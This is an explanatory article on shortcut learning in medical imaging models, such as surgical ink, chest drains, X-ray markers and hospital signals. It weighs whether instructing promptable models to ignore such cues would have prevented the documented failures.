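# Shortcut failures in clinical prediction models, and whether instructions to ignore a cue could have prevented them

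## Shortcuts in clinical prediction and what an instruction to ignore a cue would have to do

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease, or will develop one, from data such as an X-ray, a photograph of a mole, blood results, or the text of a medical record. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that there are more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19 alone, and that very few models of any kind reach routine use. These models are harder to judge than they seem, because a model can score very well on a test while detecting little of the disease itself. Several medical imaging models got much of their score from hospital markers, scanner traces, ink on the skin, or the chest drains of patients already under treatment.

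Most of those models were image classifiers that took a picture and returned a number, with no way to receive written instructions. Many newer systems also accept instructions, so a user might tell one to ignore the ink. Whether such an instruction would have prevented the earlier failures is a counterfactual question. Answering it requires being clear about what the failure consists of and what the instruction would need to do.

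### How training produces a shortcut

A fixed classifier is a model trained to make one prediction, with only the image or the record as input. Developers start with labeled cases, say 50,000 chest X-rays, each marked "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". For each image, the model outputs *p*, its estimate of the probability of pneumonia. A loss function then compares the estimate with the label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is −log *p* for a patient with pneumonia and −log(1 − *p*) for a patient without it, so the loss is large for a confident wrong answer and close to zero for a confident right one. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this over many passes through the data.

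Nothing in that training procedure refers to lungs. A cue is any feature of the input that a model could use to reach its answer, whether or not it is evidence of disease. A white patch in the lung and a metal letter in the corner of the film are both cues. If both correlate with the label, using either one lowers the loss. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that the whole problem arises because training offers no grounds for choosing between two features that lower the loss by the same amount.

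A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, and that may stop predicting the label elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) did much to popularize the term, and illustrated it with a toy network that sorted pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing once the shapes moved, because it had learned their positions. Rules based on shape, the number of white pixels and position all fitted the training pictures, and more pictures of the same kind could not have distinguished between them. Geirhos and colleagues add that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning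 once it has found a simple predictor, so an easy shortcut can prevent it from also learning the real sign.

A cue's presence in the data does not prove that a particular model uses it. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, distinguish three situations that people often confuse. First, hospital and disease may be correlated in the data without the model using that correlation. Second, a researcher may be able to recover the hospital from the model's internal activity, which shows only that the model encodes the hospital. Third, the model may rely on the cue, a stronger condition in which changing only the cue changes the answer. The natural measure of reliance is the cue effect, the difference between a model's answers on the same cases with and without the cue.

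### Two hospitals and a misleading score

The standard metric for a model that distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC measures only ranking, so a model can have a high AUC even if its predicted probabilities are far off.

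Suppose developers pool 1,000 patients from hospital A, of whom 300 are sick, with 1,000 from hospital B, of whom 10 are sick. The model has learned to recognise the hospital, perhaps from a marker in the corner of the film, and nothing else. It gives every patient from A a score of 0.30 and every patient from B a score of 0.01. Pairing each of the 310 sick patients with each of the 1,690 healthy ones gives 523,900 pairs:

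| Sick patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Higher score | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 300 × 990 = 297,000 | sick patient | 297,000 |
| A | A | 300 × 700 = 210,000 | tie | 105,000 |
| B | B | 10 × 990 = 9,900 | tie | 4,950 |
| B | A | 10 × 700 = 7,000 | healthy patient | 0 |
| All | All | 523,900 | | 406,950 |

The pooled AUC is 406,950 / 523,900, or about 0.78. Within each hospital, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is exactly 0.5, and the model can't help a doctor at either one tell which of two patients is ill. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found the same effect in real data in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They got an AUC of 0.861 by ranking chest X-rays from two hospital systems only by each system's pneumonia rate.

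Training favours this shortcut because it lowers the loss. A model with no information does best by predicting the overall rate for everyone, 310 / 2,000 = 0.155, which gives an average cross-entropy of 0.431 (in natural logarithms). Predicting each hospital's own rate lowers this to 0.333, a 23 per cent reduction. To do that, the model only has to read one marker, which is probably much easier to detect than a faint shadow in a lung.

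A shortcut is harder to detect in a model that also has some real skill. Such a model might rank sick patients above healthy ones 75 per cent of the time within each hospital, but also rank every patient from hospital A above every patient from hospital B. It would correctly rank all 297,000 pairs of a sick patient from A and a healthy one from B, none of the 7,000 pairs of a healthy patient from A and a sick one from B, and three quarters of the 219,900 pairs within a hospital. Its pooled AUC would be 0.88, but for a doctor working in either hospital it would be 0.75.

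An internal test uses held-out cases from the same source as the training data, so the hospital-reading model would again have an AUC of about 0.78 and seem to be confirmed. External validation uses patients from hospitals or scanners that supplied no training data. At a third hospital whose films carry neither marker, the model would have no hospital cue to use, and its AUC should fall to about 0.5, the level of guessing. If hospitals A and B swapped case loads, its AUC would fall to 0.22.

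Definitions of "external" validation vary, and the looser ones can hide shortcut failures. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* includes tests on later patients from the same hospital, which may still use the same markers and scanners. According to the same paper, one good external result does not establish that a model is valid everywhere. A deployment audit studies a model's performance and effects after it has entered clinical use.

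### What "ignore it" means

Instructed suppression means telling a model in words to stop relying on a cue, without changing its weights or the rest of its input. It requires a language or vision-language model that takes written instructions along with the case. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), a study of misleading correlations in general images, uses a prompt that tells the model some image features may be spuriously associated with some of the answer options. The prompt then instructs the model to describe those features and answer without using them.

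Four other remedies aim at the same failure by different means:

- Cropping or masking takes the cue out of the image, so the model never receives it.
- Rebalancing changes the mix of training cases, for instance by repeating the sick patients from hospital B, until the cue no longer predicts the label.
- Penalising reliance adds a term to the training loss that grows when the model's output responds to the cue.
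- Erasure changes the model's internal representation so that the cue is no longer recoverable from it; in one version, which Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, include in their benchmark, the network trains against a second classifier that tries to predict the cue.

An instruction to ignore a cue leaves the cue in the image and the learned association in the model's weights. The model will still encode the cue, and arguably must, since it needs some representation of a chest drain to follow an instruction about chest drains. The instruction can still work if the model's output does not depend on the cue. Fel and colleagues give the example of a résumé-screening model, which may represent an applicant's gender as long as the score does not depend on it. A training penalty builds this independence into the weights, whereas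 an instruction has to produce it each time the model computes an answer.

An instruction to ignore a cue is appealing because a hospital that bought its model could write one in an afternoon, without training data or access to the weights.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the claim that an instruction would have prevented a given shortcut failure runs as follows.

1. Someone could have named the cue beforehand.
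2. The model can take the instruction and tell the cue from the disease.
3. The instruction reduces the model's reliance on the cue.
4. Valid evidence survives: the model goes on using the features that do indicate disease.
5. Someone can check that it worked.

Therefore the instruction would have prevented the failure. This conclusion requires all the premises, so a case that satisfies only four of them is still a failure. Checking is necessary because, even if an unchecked instruction had succeeded by luck, nobody would have had grounds for trusting the model, and having those grounds is most of what prevention means in a hospital.

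**Naming the cue.** Shortcuts that have already been found can be easy to name. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists surgical skin markings, chest drains and the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray, and a clinician could name any of these in a sentence. The same paper also describes cues that networks exploit but people cannot readily see, and traces of age, sex or race that may run through whole datasets. Deciding which attributes count as spurious takes medical expertise, as *SpurCon* (2026) points out. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) calls it impractical to track every potential spurious feature, because there are so many sources and hospitals record them inconsistently. A general warning like the one in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* doesn't need a list, but the model then has to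 find the cue as well as ignore it.

**Telling the cue from the disease.** The second premise requires a model that can accept a written instruction, which is the easier part, and that can recognise the disease well enough to answer without the cue. The evidence for the latter is mixed. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) used software to replace lesions in images with plausible tissue, then asked nine commercial models whether the finding was present. For comparison, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in each image and left the lesion intact. The models were right on 83 to 89 per cent of the original lesion images, but they still reported the finding on 41 to 62 per cent of the 219 images from which it had been erased.

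The models responded to the lesion to some degree. They answered "absent" or referred the case 27 to 47 percentage points more often after the erasure than after the control edit. An erasure can also leave part of a lesion behind, in which case reporting the finding would be reasonable. Specialists accepted 20 of the 36 erasures they examined, and on those 20 the models still reported the finding 43 per cent of the time. Twenty images is a small number, but the result makes it unlikely that leftover traces explain the whole effect. Many of the answers were based on something else, perhaps the wording of the question or the surrounding anatomy, and ruling out one cue does not remove the others.

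**Reducing reliance.** Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, varied the clinical history and the phrasing of the prompt, and found that text dominated the models' decisions even when the image held the evidence. Irrelevant reports swayed the answers, and minor changes of wording could reverse a correct reading of the image. If text has that much influence, an instruction to ignore a cue has a good chance of changing the answers, but it is much less clear that it will change them as intended, or that two phrasings of it will have the same effect. The third premise requires the cue effect to shrink, which a model's statement that it ignored the drain does not establish.

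Ideally, a model would ignore a cue where it misleads and still use it where it is valid evidence. Phuntsho and colleagues argue that nuisance and clinical information cannot always be separated, because scanner, hospital and protocol can be associated with severity or referral as well as with artefacts. Forcing a model to ignore them can remove a shortcut, suppress legitimate information, or do both.

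A patient at hospital A is thirty times as likely to be sick as a patient at hospital B, and a doctor who wanted an accurate probability would take that into account. But the hospital doesn't help the doctor decide which of two patients at A is ill. "Ignore the hospital" is therefore right for ranking patients within one hospital and wrong for estimating an individual's risk. Unless the instruction specifies the task, it is unclear whether the hospital should be used.

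An outside reader cannot see whether a model relies on a cue. As Fel and colleagues observe, a judge can notice that a résumé mentions gender but not whether the score depends on it. An internal test will not reveal reliance either, as the stars and moons example shows. To find out, somebody has to change the cue, hold the rest fixed and compare the answers, as Gurram and colleagues did with lesions. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither report shortcut learning nor test for it.

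### Fixed classifiers and promptable models

Fixed classifiers do not meet the second premise because they have no input for words, so an instruction could not have prevented their shortcut failures. The useful question is what a promptable model would do on the same task and cases, with the cue present and an instruction to ignore it.

Replacing a fixed classifier with a promptable model can also change accuracy. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested both kinds of model on the same yes-or-no questions about whether a finding was present on a chest X-ray. The fixed classifier, a simple statistical model on top of a frozen image network, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on cases with and without the finding) of 68.5 per cent, higher than all three promptable models whose answers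 depended on the image.

The researchers also swapped in another patient's X-ray with the opposite label. The fixed classifier changed 59.5 per cent of its previously correct answers, and the three promptable models changed 48 to 54 per cent. A fourth promptable model, built for medicine, answered yes to every question whatever the image showed. These were open-weight systems, and stronger commercial ones may read X-rays better. Still, a hospital that replaced a fixed classifier with a model it could instruct might have ended up with one whose answers depended less on the image.

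The classifier in the two-hospital example learned its shortcut from 2,000 cases. A general-purpose promptable model has probably never trained on those labels, so it may have no tendency to associate hospital A with disease. If it has no such tendency and performs well at a third hospital when told to ignore the cue, the improvement comes from changing the model rather than from the instruction. A fair test of the instruction therefore compares the same promptable model with and without it, on the same images.

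To reproduce the original failure faithfully, a developer would first fine-tune the promptable model by continuing its training on the lopsided cases. Phuntsho and colleagues note that full fine-tuning lets site-specific signals reshape a model's entire representation. The instruction would then have to override an association that training had just reinforced, which is a harder test than telling a model that hasn't been fine-tuned to ignore a mark it may never have relied on.

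## Marks, devices and text that can be seen in the image

A cue is easiest to name beforehand when it is an object a person can point to. The main examples come from studies published between 2019 and 2024, all of image networks that could not take instructions. These studies show how much each cue changed the scores and how late anyone noticed it.

### Ink and rulers on the skin

Clinicians often circle a suspicious mole in ink or lay a ruler beside it. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) describes such marks as encoding the clinician's suspected diagnosis. A network that learns to use them is partly copying the clinician's opinion.

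The cleanest measurement of the effect of ink comes from *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). The network under test already had European approval as a medical device, and its training set held more than 120,000 magnified skin images. In the second half of 2018, the researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without gentian violet, a dye for marking skin before surgery. They also cropped the images to cut the ink out. Converted from percentages to counts, the results were:

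| Images | Melanomas caught (of 23) | Benign moles flagged (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Ink more than tripled the false alarms. The same lesions were tested with and without it, so this increase is close to a direct measure of the cue's effect. The AUC fell by much less, because a cue that raises nearly every lesion's score leaves most of the ranking intact while pushing many benign moles over the threshold for "melanoma". Heat maps, which shade the pixels that most affect a network's output, linked the false alarms to the ink. The researchers suggested that ink may have been more common on the melanomas in the training set.

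Any dermatologist could have named this cue, since dermatologists draw the skin markings, but the network reached the market before anyone did. Even researchers who knew about the problem did not always remove it. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cited earlier evidence on skin markings but kept marked images in its data, on the grounds that every lesion in the set needed excision and so there were no benign moles to flag by mistake. That is a fair point, but the paper also acknowledged a theoretical risk that clinicians outline thicker melanomas more often, which would have given its network a shortcut for telling invasive melanomas from in situ ones.

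There is less evidence on rulers. In *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019) describe an algorithm that was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers were correlated with malignancy in the data. They give the direction of the effect but not its size. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Kommoss and colleagues tested a melanoma network already on the market by digitally superimposing several manufacturers' scale bars on images of the same 130 lesions. This edit is cleaner than ink on skin because the rest of the image stays identical.

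### Calipers on ultrasound images

During a pregnancy scan, a sonographer measures the fetus in certain standard views, such as a slice through the head. *Whole-examination AI estimation of fetal biometrics from 20-week ultrasound scans* (2024) describes how the sonographer freezes the video at a suitable view, overlays a text label and a pair of calipers, usually joined by a dotted line, and saves the frame. The project used text-recognition software to label each frozen frame by view from its on-screen text. A network trained on such frames with the text left in could identify the view from the text instead of the anatomy.

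Lin and colleagues looked for the same problem in a network that outlines organs, a task that seems safer because a caliper gives little help with an organ's exact edge. They used 3,775 third-trimester images and scored each outline with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that the predicted and correct outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. A perfect match scores 100 per cent. When they painted the text and calipers out of the test images, the average score fell from 77.0 to 70.9 per cent for views of the head, and from 76.3 to 71.8 per cent for the cervix. It fell by about three points for the abdomen and two for the femur.

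Painting something out can damage an image, which might explain part of the drop. A second test avoids this problem. Lin and colleagues tracked the network's outlines in 110 screen recordings from one hospital while the sonographer annotated a frozen frame. Although the underlying ultrasound image did not change, the outlines from the start and end of the annotation overlapped by only 82.4 per cent for the cervix and 89.1 per cent for the head, compared with 97.0 and 98.4 per cent for a network trained on images without the annotations.

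A hospital might want to run such a network during the scan to highlight organs, before the sonographer has placed any calipers. The network would then have to work without a cue that was present throughout its training.

### Chest drains and patients already under treatment

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, and it can be fatal if untreated. The usual treatment is a drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. In ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, many of the X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" show patients who already have a drain.

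In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) had a radiologist review the mistakes of a widely used kind of network. Many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no chest drain. Oakden-Rayner, who is a radiologist, then labeled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not, and 80 per cent had one. The overall AUC was 0.87, similar to earlier published work, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The positive predictive value, the share of the network's alarms that are correct, was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without.

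The network therefore did worst on patients without a drain. These patients needed it most, because a pneumothorax with a drain in it is usually no longer dangerous. Someone deciding whether to buy or approve the system based on the 0.87 would not have known this.

A gap between patients with and without a drain does not quite prove that a model relies on the drain, because pneumothoraces that get a drain may be larger and easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) makes that explanation less likely. In two chest X-ray datasets, a network's confidence that a pneumothorax was present was consistently higher for films with a drain. This held for men and women, and for films with and without a pneumothorax. The size of a pneumothorax can't explain a higher score on a film that has none. The evidence for reliance on drains is good but somewhat weaker than the ink study's, because it compares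 different patients, whereas the ink study photographed the same mole twice.

The collection's post-treatment films were still a problem in November 2026, when *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) cited them among its reasons for repeating its main result on another dataset, in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax by hand.

### Letters, arrows and shoulders on covid-19 X-rays

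In 2020 many research teams reported neural networks that detected covid-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. The teams often took the positive films from one source and the negative films from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the letter marking the patient's left or right side, then predicted the label perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this kind. Its 408 positive films came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and its negatives were the 112,120 films of ChestX-ray14. They also built a second dataset that should have been safer, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative films from the same region of Spain. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

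In the later version of the work, a chapter of DeGrave's *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), the AUC fell from 0.992 on the internal test to 0.76 on the external test for one training set, and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, those are losses of 47 and 60 per cent. DeGrave and colleagues similarly report that networks trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance. Drawing both classes from a single region did not prevent the drop.

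The researchers considered other explanations for the gap. Some patients in the Spanish data had a positive laboratory test but may have had no visible signs of covid-19 on the film, which would make the external task unfairly hard. The gap remained when the researchers counted as positive only films on which a radiologist had noted signs of covid-19. It also remained with simpler networks.

The researchers first used heat maps to find out what the networks were using. Some highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters marking left and right, and sometimes arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to turn negative films into convincing positives and vice versa. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also often added or removed letters and altered the borders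 of the image.

Finally, they edited films by hand. In one pair, they swapped the letters between a positive and a negative film. The log odds of covid-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative film, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. By the reported *p*-values, only four of those raised the negative film's score by more, and none lowered the positive film's score by as much. In another negative film, moving the shoulders up to the top corners multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures indicate how much the cue could change the output for individual films, but not how much it usually did.

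Unlike the letters, the difference in shoulder height between positive and negative films appeared in both datasets, so a network that relied on it would also have scored higher on the external test. The external AUCs of 0.70 and 0.76 may therefore still overstate how much the networks had learned about the disease. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of covid-19.

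### Missing markers on mammograms

A view marker is a small label on a mammogram that records which breast the image shows and from which angle. In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) erased the breast from every image and trained a network to predict cancer from the markers alone. The network's AUC was 0.691 on exams from a US hospital and 0.542, barely better than guessing, on exams from a British collection.

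The network had picked up on the absence of the marker in the US images. In the training data, the cancer rate was 2.6 per cent among images without a marker and 1.2 per cent among images with one. The experiment shows that a network could learn this cue from the images, but not that a network given the whole mammogram would have relied on it, because Tsue and colleagues removed all markings outside the breast before training their main models.

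The first of those models had an AUC of 0.945 on the two sources together, but only 0.838 on the US exams and 0.892 on the British ones. The combined figure was higher because of the image source, by the same arithmetic as in the two-hospital example. View markers can't be responsible, as the model never received them. Among the test exams, 31.4 per cent of the British ones showed cancer, against 0.9 per cent of the American ones. Of all the possible pairs of one cancer exam and one healthy exam, 77 per cent match a British cancer with an American healthy exam. Given the images, a separate network could tell the two sources apart with an AUC of 0.954.

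Tsue and colleagues then retrained the model, drawing half the cancers and half the healthy exams from each source. The AUC rose to 0.861 on the US exams and 0.918 on the British ones, but the pooled AUC fell to 0.920. A developer who looked only at the pooled AUC would have rejected the better model. The US improvement is uncertain because that test set had only 102 cancers and the confidence intervals overlap widely. All the test exams also came from the two sources that supplied the training data, so how the model would perform at a third hospital is unknown.

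### Who could have named the cue

Each visible mark in this section can be described in a short sentence once someone has found it. Whether anyone could have written that sentence beforehand depends on what they knew about both the mark and the data.

| Cue | Who could have listed it | What else they needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ink and rulers on skin | Dermatologist | Clinicians mark suspicious moles more often |
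| Calipers and text on ultrasound | Sonographer | Live images do not have them |
| Chest drain | Radiologist | Most of the "pneumothorax" films showed treated patients |
| Letters and arrows on covid-19 X-rays | Radiographer | Positive and negative films came from different sources |
| Shoulder height, image borders | Perhaps nobody | How the two collections differed on average |
| Missing view marker | Perhaps nobody | Cancer was twice as common without one |

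One person could have written an instruction to ignore ink, rulers and calipers, using knowledge from daily work. For drains and covid-19 letters, the instruction needed two kinds of knowledge that different people often hold. A radiologist knows that a drain follows the diagnosis, but a developer working from a spreadsheet of labels would not know that four fifths of the positive patients had one. Opening a few dozen of the films would have shown this. Missing the letters was even less excusable, because there was earlier evidence that networks can exploit text on X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues cite Zech and colleagues' 2018 work on hospital differences in pneumonia detection as such evidence.

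The missing view marker and the shoulder height look obvious only in hindsight. A radiographer asked to list distracting features of a mammogram might well mention the markers, but would have no reason to guess that their absence was associated with cancer. Finding that association required comparing cancer rates with and without the markers. Researchers recognized shoulder height as a cue after heat maps highlighted it, and they could also see systematic differences between the collections when they averaged the images in each one.

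Oakden-Rayner and colleagues write that experts can list in advance the subgroups they think matter and label the test data accordingly, but the list is only as good as their understanding, and new treatments can make it obsolete. Reviewing errors, which is how the drains were discovered, doesn't require a list, but the reviewer has to spot a pattern and can easily miss a rare one. The researchers also tried an automatic method that groups the positive films by the network's internal activity, though a person still had to look at the groups and recognise the drain. In one group, which had few errors, 84 per cent of the films had a drain, compared with 17 per cent in another group, which had many errors.

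*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that the standard audit, which compares performance across recorded attributes, misses image properties that nobody recorded. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advised involving clinicians in study design and data collection and working with them to identify confounders. This would probably have caught the ink, the drains and the letters, but is less likely to have caught the missing markers.

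An instruction can also name the right object and still not address the errors. "Ignore the ink" applies to the images the model got wrong, because the false alarms were on moles with ink beside them. But the dangerous errors involving chest drains were on films without a drain, where "ignore any chest drain" refers to nothing in the image. A more careful instruction would say that the lack of a drain is no evidence against a pneumothorax. Live ultrasound frames have no calipers to ignore either, and the view marker was informative when it was missing. Even the careful wording would only stop the model from drawing the wrong inference, not enable it to see a small pneumothorax, a skill that a network that learned mostly from patients with drains may never have acquired.

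### Cropping the mark out instead

A developer who can name a mark can often remove it, which seems safer than instructing a model to ignore it, and for several of these cues it is. Tsue and colleagues removed the view markers by deleting everything outside the breast, a single rule that loses no clinical information. In the ink study, cropping left 3 false alarms, compared with 17 on the photographs that never had ink. A network that perfectly followed an instruction to ignore the ink would presumably also have produced 17. Cropping did better, perhaps because it also removed other distracting features of the surrounding skin.

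Cropping works less well when the mark lies over the relevant tissue. *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images* (2023) dealt with text and calipers in the clinically relevant part of the image, where cropping could not separate them from the anatomy. The marks were always yellow, so they were easy to find, but covering them with black boxes left their position and the geometry of the calipers visible. A network could still use the boxes as it had used the calipers. The researchers then filled the gaps with noise, and compared six methods in all. Lin and colleagues used that paper's technique of painting in plausible tissue to train the network whose outlines remained stable, so the problem with calipers has a workable remedy that needs no instruction to ignore them.

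Cropping can also create a shortcut. In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues trained a network to outline skin lesions on a public dataset whose images mostly have the lesion in the middle. Networks of this type usually add a band of zeros around the image to preserve the output's size, and this band lets the network detect how close a pixel is to the edge. Since pixels near the edge were almost always healthy skin, the network learned to label them as healthy, and it failed on lesions near the border. No dermatologist would have thought to warn about the band of zeros, but training on off-centre crops solved the problem.

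Cropping the covid-19 films tightly around the lungs would remove the letters and probably the shoulders, but it would leave the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which the heat maps also highlighted.

The chest drain is the hardest of these marks to remove. It often crosses the part of the film where a radiologist looks for the edge of the collapsed lung, so cropping it out would remove that edge too, and a black mask would still reveal the drain by its shape. An instruction to ignore the drain would at least leave the lung visible. A drain can also be legitimate clinical information, which is another reason not to delete it from every film.

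## Hospital, scanner and care signals that no single mark carries

Ink, calipers and chest drains each take up a particular part of an image, but the hospital, the scanner and the urgency of the request can slightly change brightness, texture, positioning and compression across the whole X-ray. A user can still write "ignore the hospital", but nobody can identify which pixels the instruction refers to.

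### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues, who got an AUC of 0.861 from pneumonia rates alone, worked with 158,323 chest X-rays. ChestX-ray14, which comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), supplied 112,120 of them, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York 42,396, and a network of hospitals in Indiana 3,807. The share of films labeled as pneumonia was 34.2 per cent at Mount Sinai, 1.2 per cent at NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. The researchers trained one network on each of the two large collections and a third on both, then measured the AUC on films that the networks had not seen:

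| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

A developer would have advertised the pooled AUC of 0.931. Yet within each hospital, the network trained on both collections did about as well as the one trained on that hospital's films alone. If the test films had the same pneumonia rates as the full collections, about 73 per cent of the sick-healthy pairs in the pooled test matched a sick Mount Sinai patient with a healthy NIH patient. A network that had AUCs of 0.805 and 0.733 within the two hospitals and ranked every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film would then have a pooled AUC of about 0.93. Recognising the hospital can therefore account for nearly all of the apparent gain.

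The joint network also had the highest AUC in Indiana, so pooling the data did not obviously make it worse elsewhere. But the Indiana films included only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the confidence interval for the AUC runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible by drawing five new sets of 20,000 patients, half from each large collection. The overall pneumonia rate was 5 per cent in every set, and only the share of cases from each hospital changed.

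| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal AUC rose whichever hospital had more pneumonia, which is good evidence that the model relied on the hospital. If Mount Sinai's patients had merely looked sicker, moving the pneumonia cases to NIH would have lowered the pooled AUC. The fall in Indiana is less certain because the confidence intervals are wide, but all four unbalanced sets gave a lower AUC than the balanced one.

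A separate network, trained to identify the hospital system, correctly classified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark left or right. A user could name that token in an instruction. But the researchers divided the network's final layer into a grid of 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them identified an NIH film with at least 95 per cent certainty. Each region draws on a wide area of the film, so a token in one corner might influence many of them. Still, the result makes it doubtful that an instruction to ignore the token would have been enough.

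The problem also existed inside a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 films. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1 per cent against 32.8. The researchers later discovered that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency films with black and white reversed. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

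A model that followed the instruction "ignore the hospital" literally would give a film the same score whichever hospital it came from. It is easy to imagine the same film with a different token. But Mount Sinai's patients were older, 63 on average against 47 at NIH, and most of its films showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Age and frailty affect the anatomy on the film and are real evidence about pneumonia. A model that cannot separate them from the look of a particular machine has to use both or ignore both.

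Part of the link between hospital and pneumonia came from the labels rather than the images. The software that labeled Mount Sinai's films counted a film as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two collections used. No instruction about how to read an X-ray could have corrected for this difference.

### Hip fractures and the paperwork around them

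Hospitals differ in many ways, which makes it hard to tell which differences a network has learned. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) studied a single health system, Mount Sinai's, and recorded those differences individually. They trained models on 17,587 hip X-rays, 572 of them labeled "fracture". They used the image alone to try to predict the fracture, five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 facts about the patient's care, such as the scanner, the technician and the waiting time.

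All 20 predictions beat chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for the fracture itself. A model given only the facts about care predicted fractures better, with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

The researchers then tested how much of the 0.78 came from the bone. They kept the test set's 207 fracture films and selected a similar number without a fracture, choosing them to resemble the fracture cases more and more closely.

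| Films without a fracture chosen to match on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent fall | 0.67 |
| All of those plus scanner, priority and other facts about care | 0.52 |

The last figure has a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model did no better than guessing. A developer who matched only on age and sex, which is more than most do, would have concluded that the model could detect fractures.

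An instruction to ignore a cue would have left this model with very little other information to use. The model shrank each film to 299 by 299 pixels and passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs. It then kept only the ten directions along which the films varied most, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. Details as fine as a hairline crack were probably lost before the model made its prediction. If such a model could have followed "ignore the scanner and the priority of the order", its AUC would have fallen to about 0.5. That would have been a more accurate measure of how well it detected fractures than 0.78, but the model would have been no more useful to a patient.

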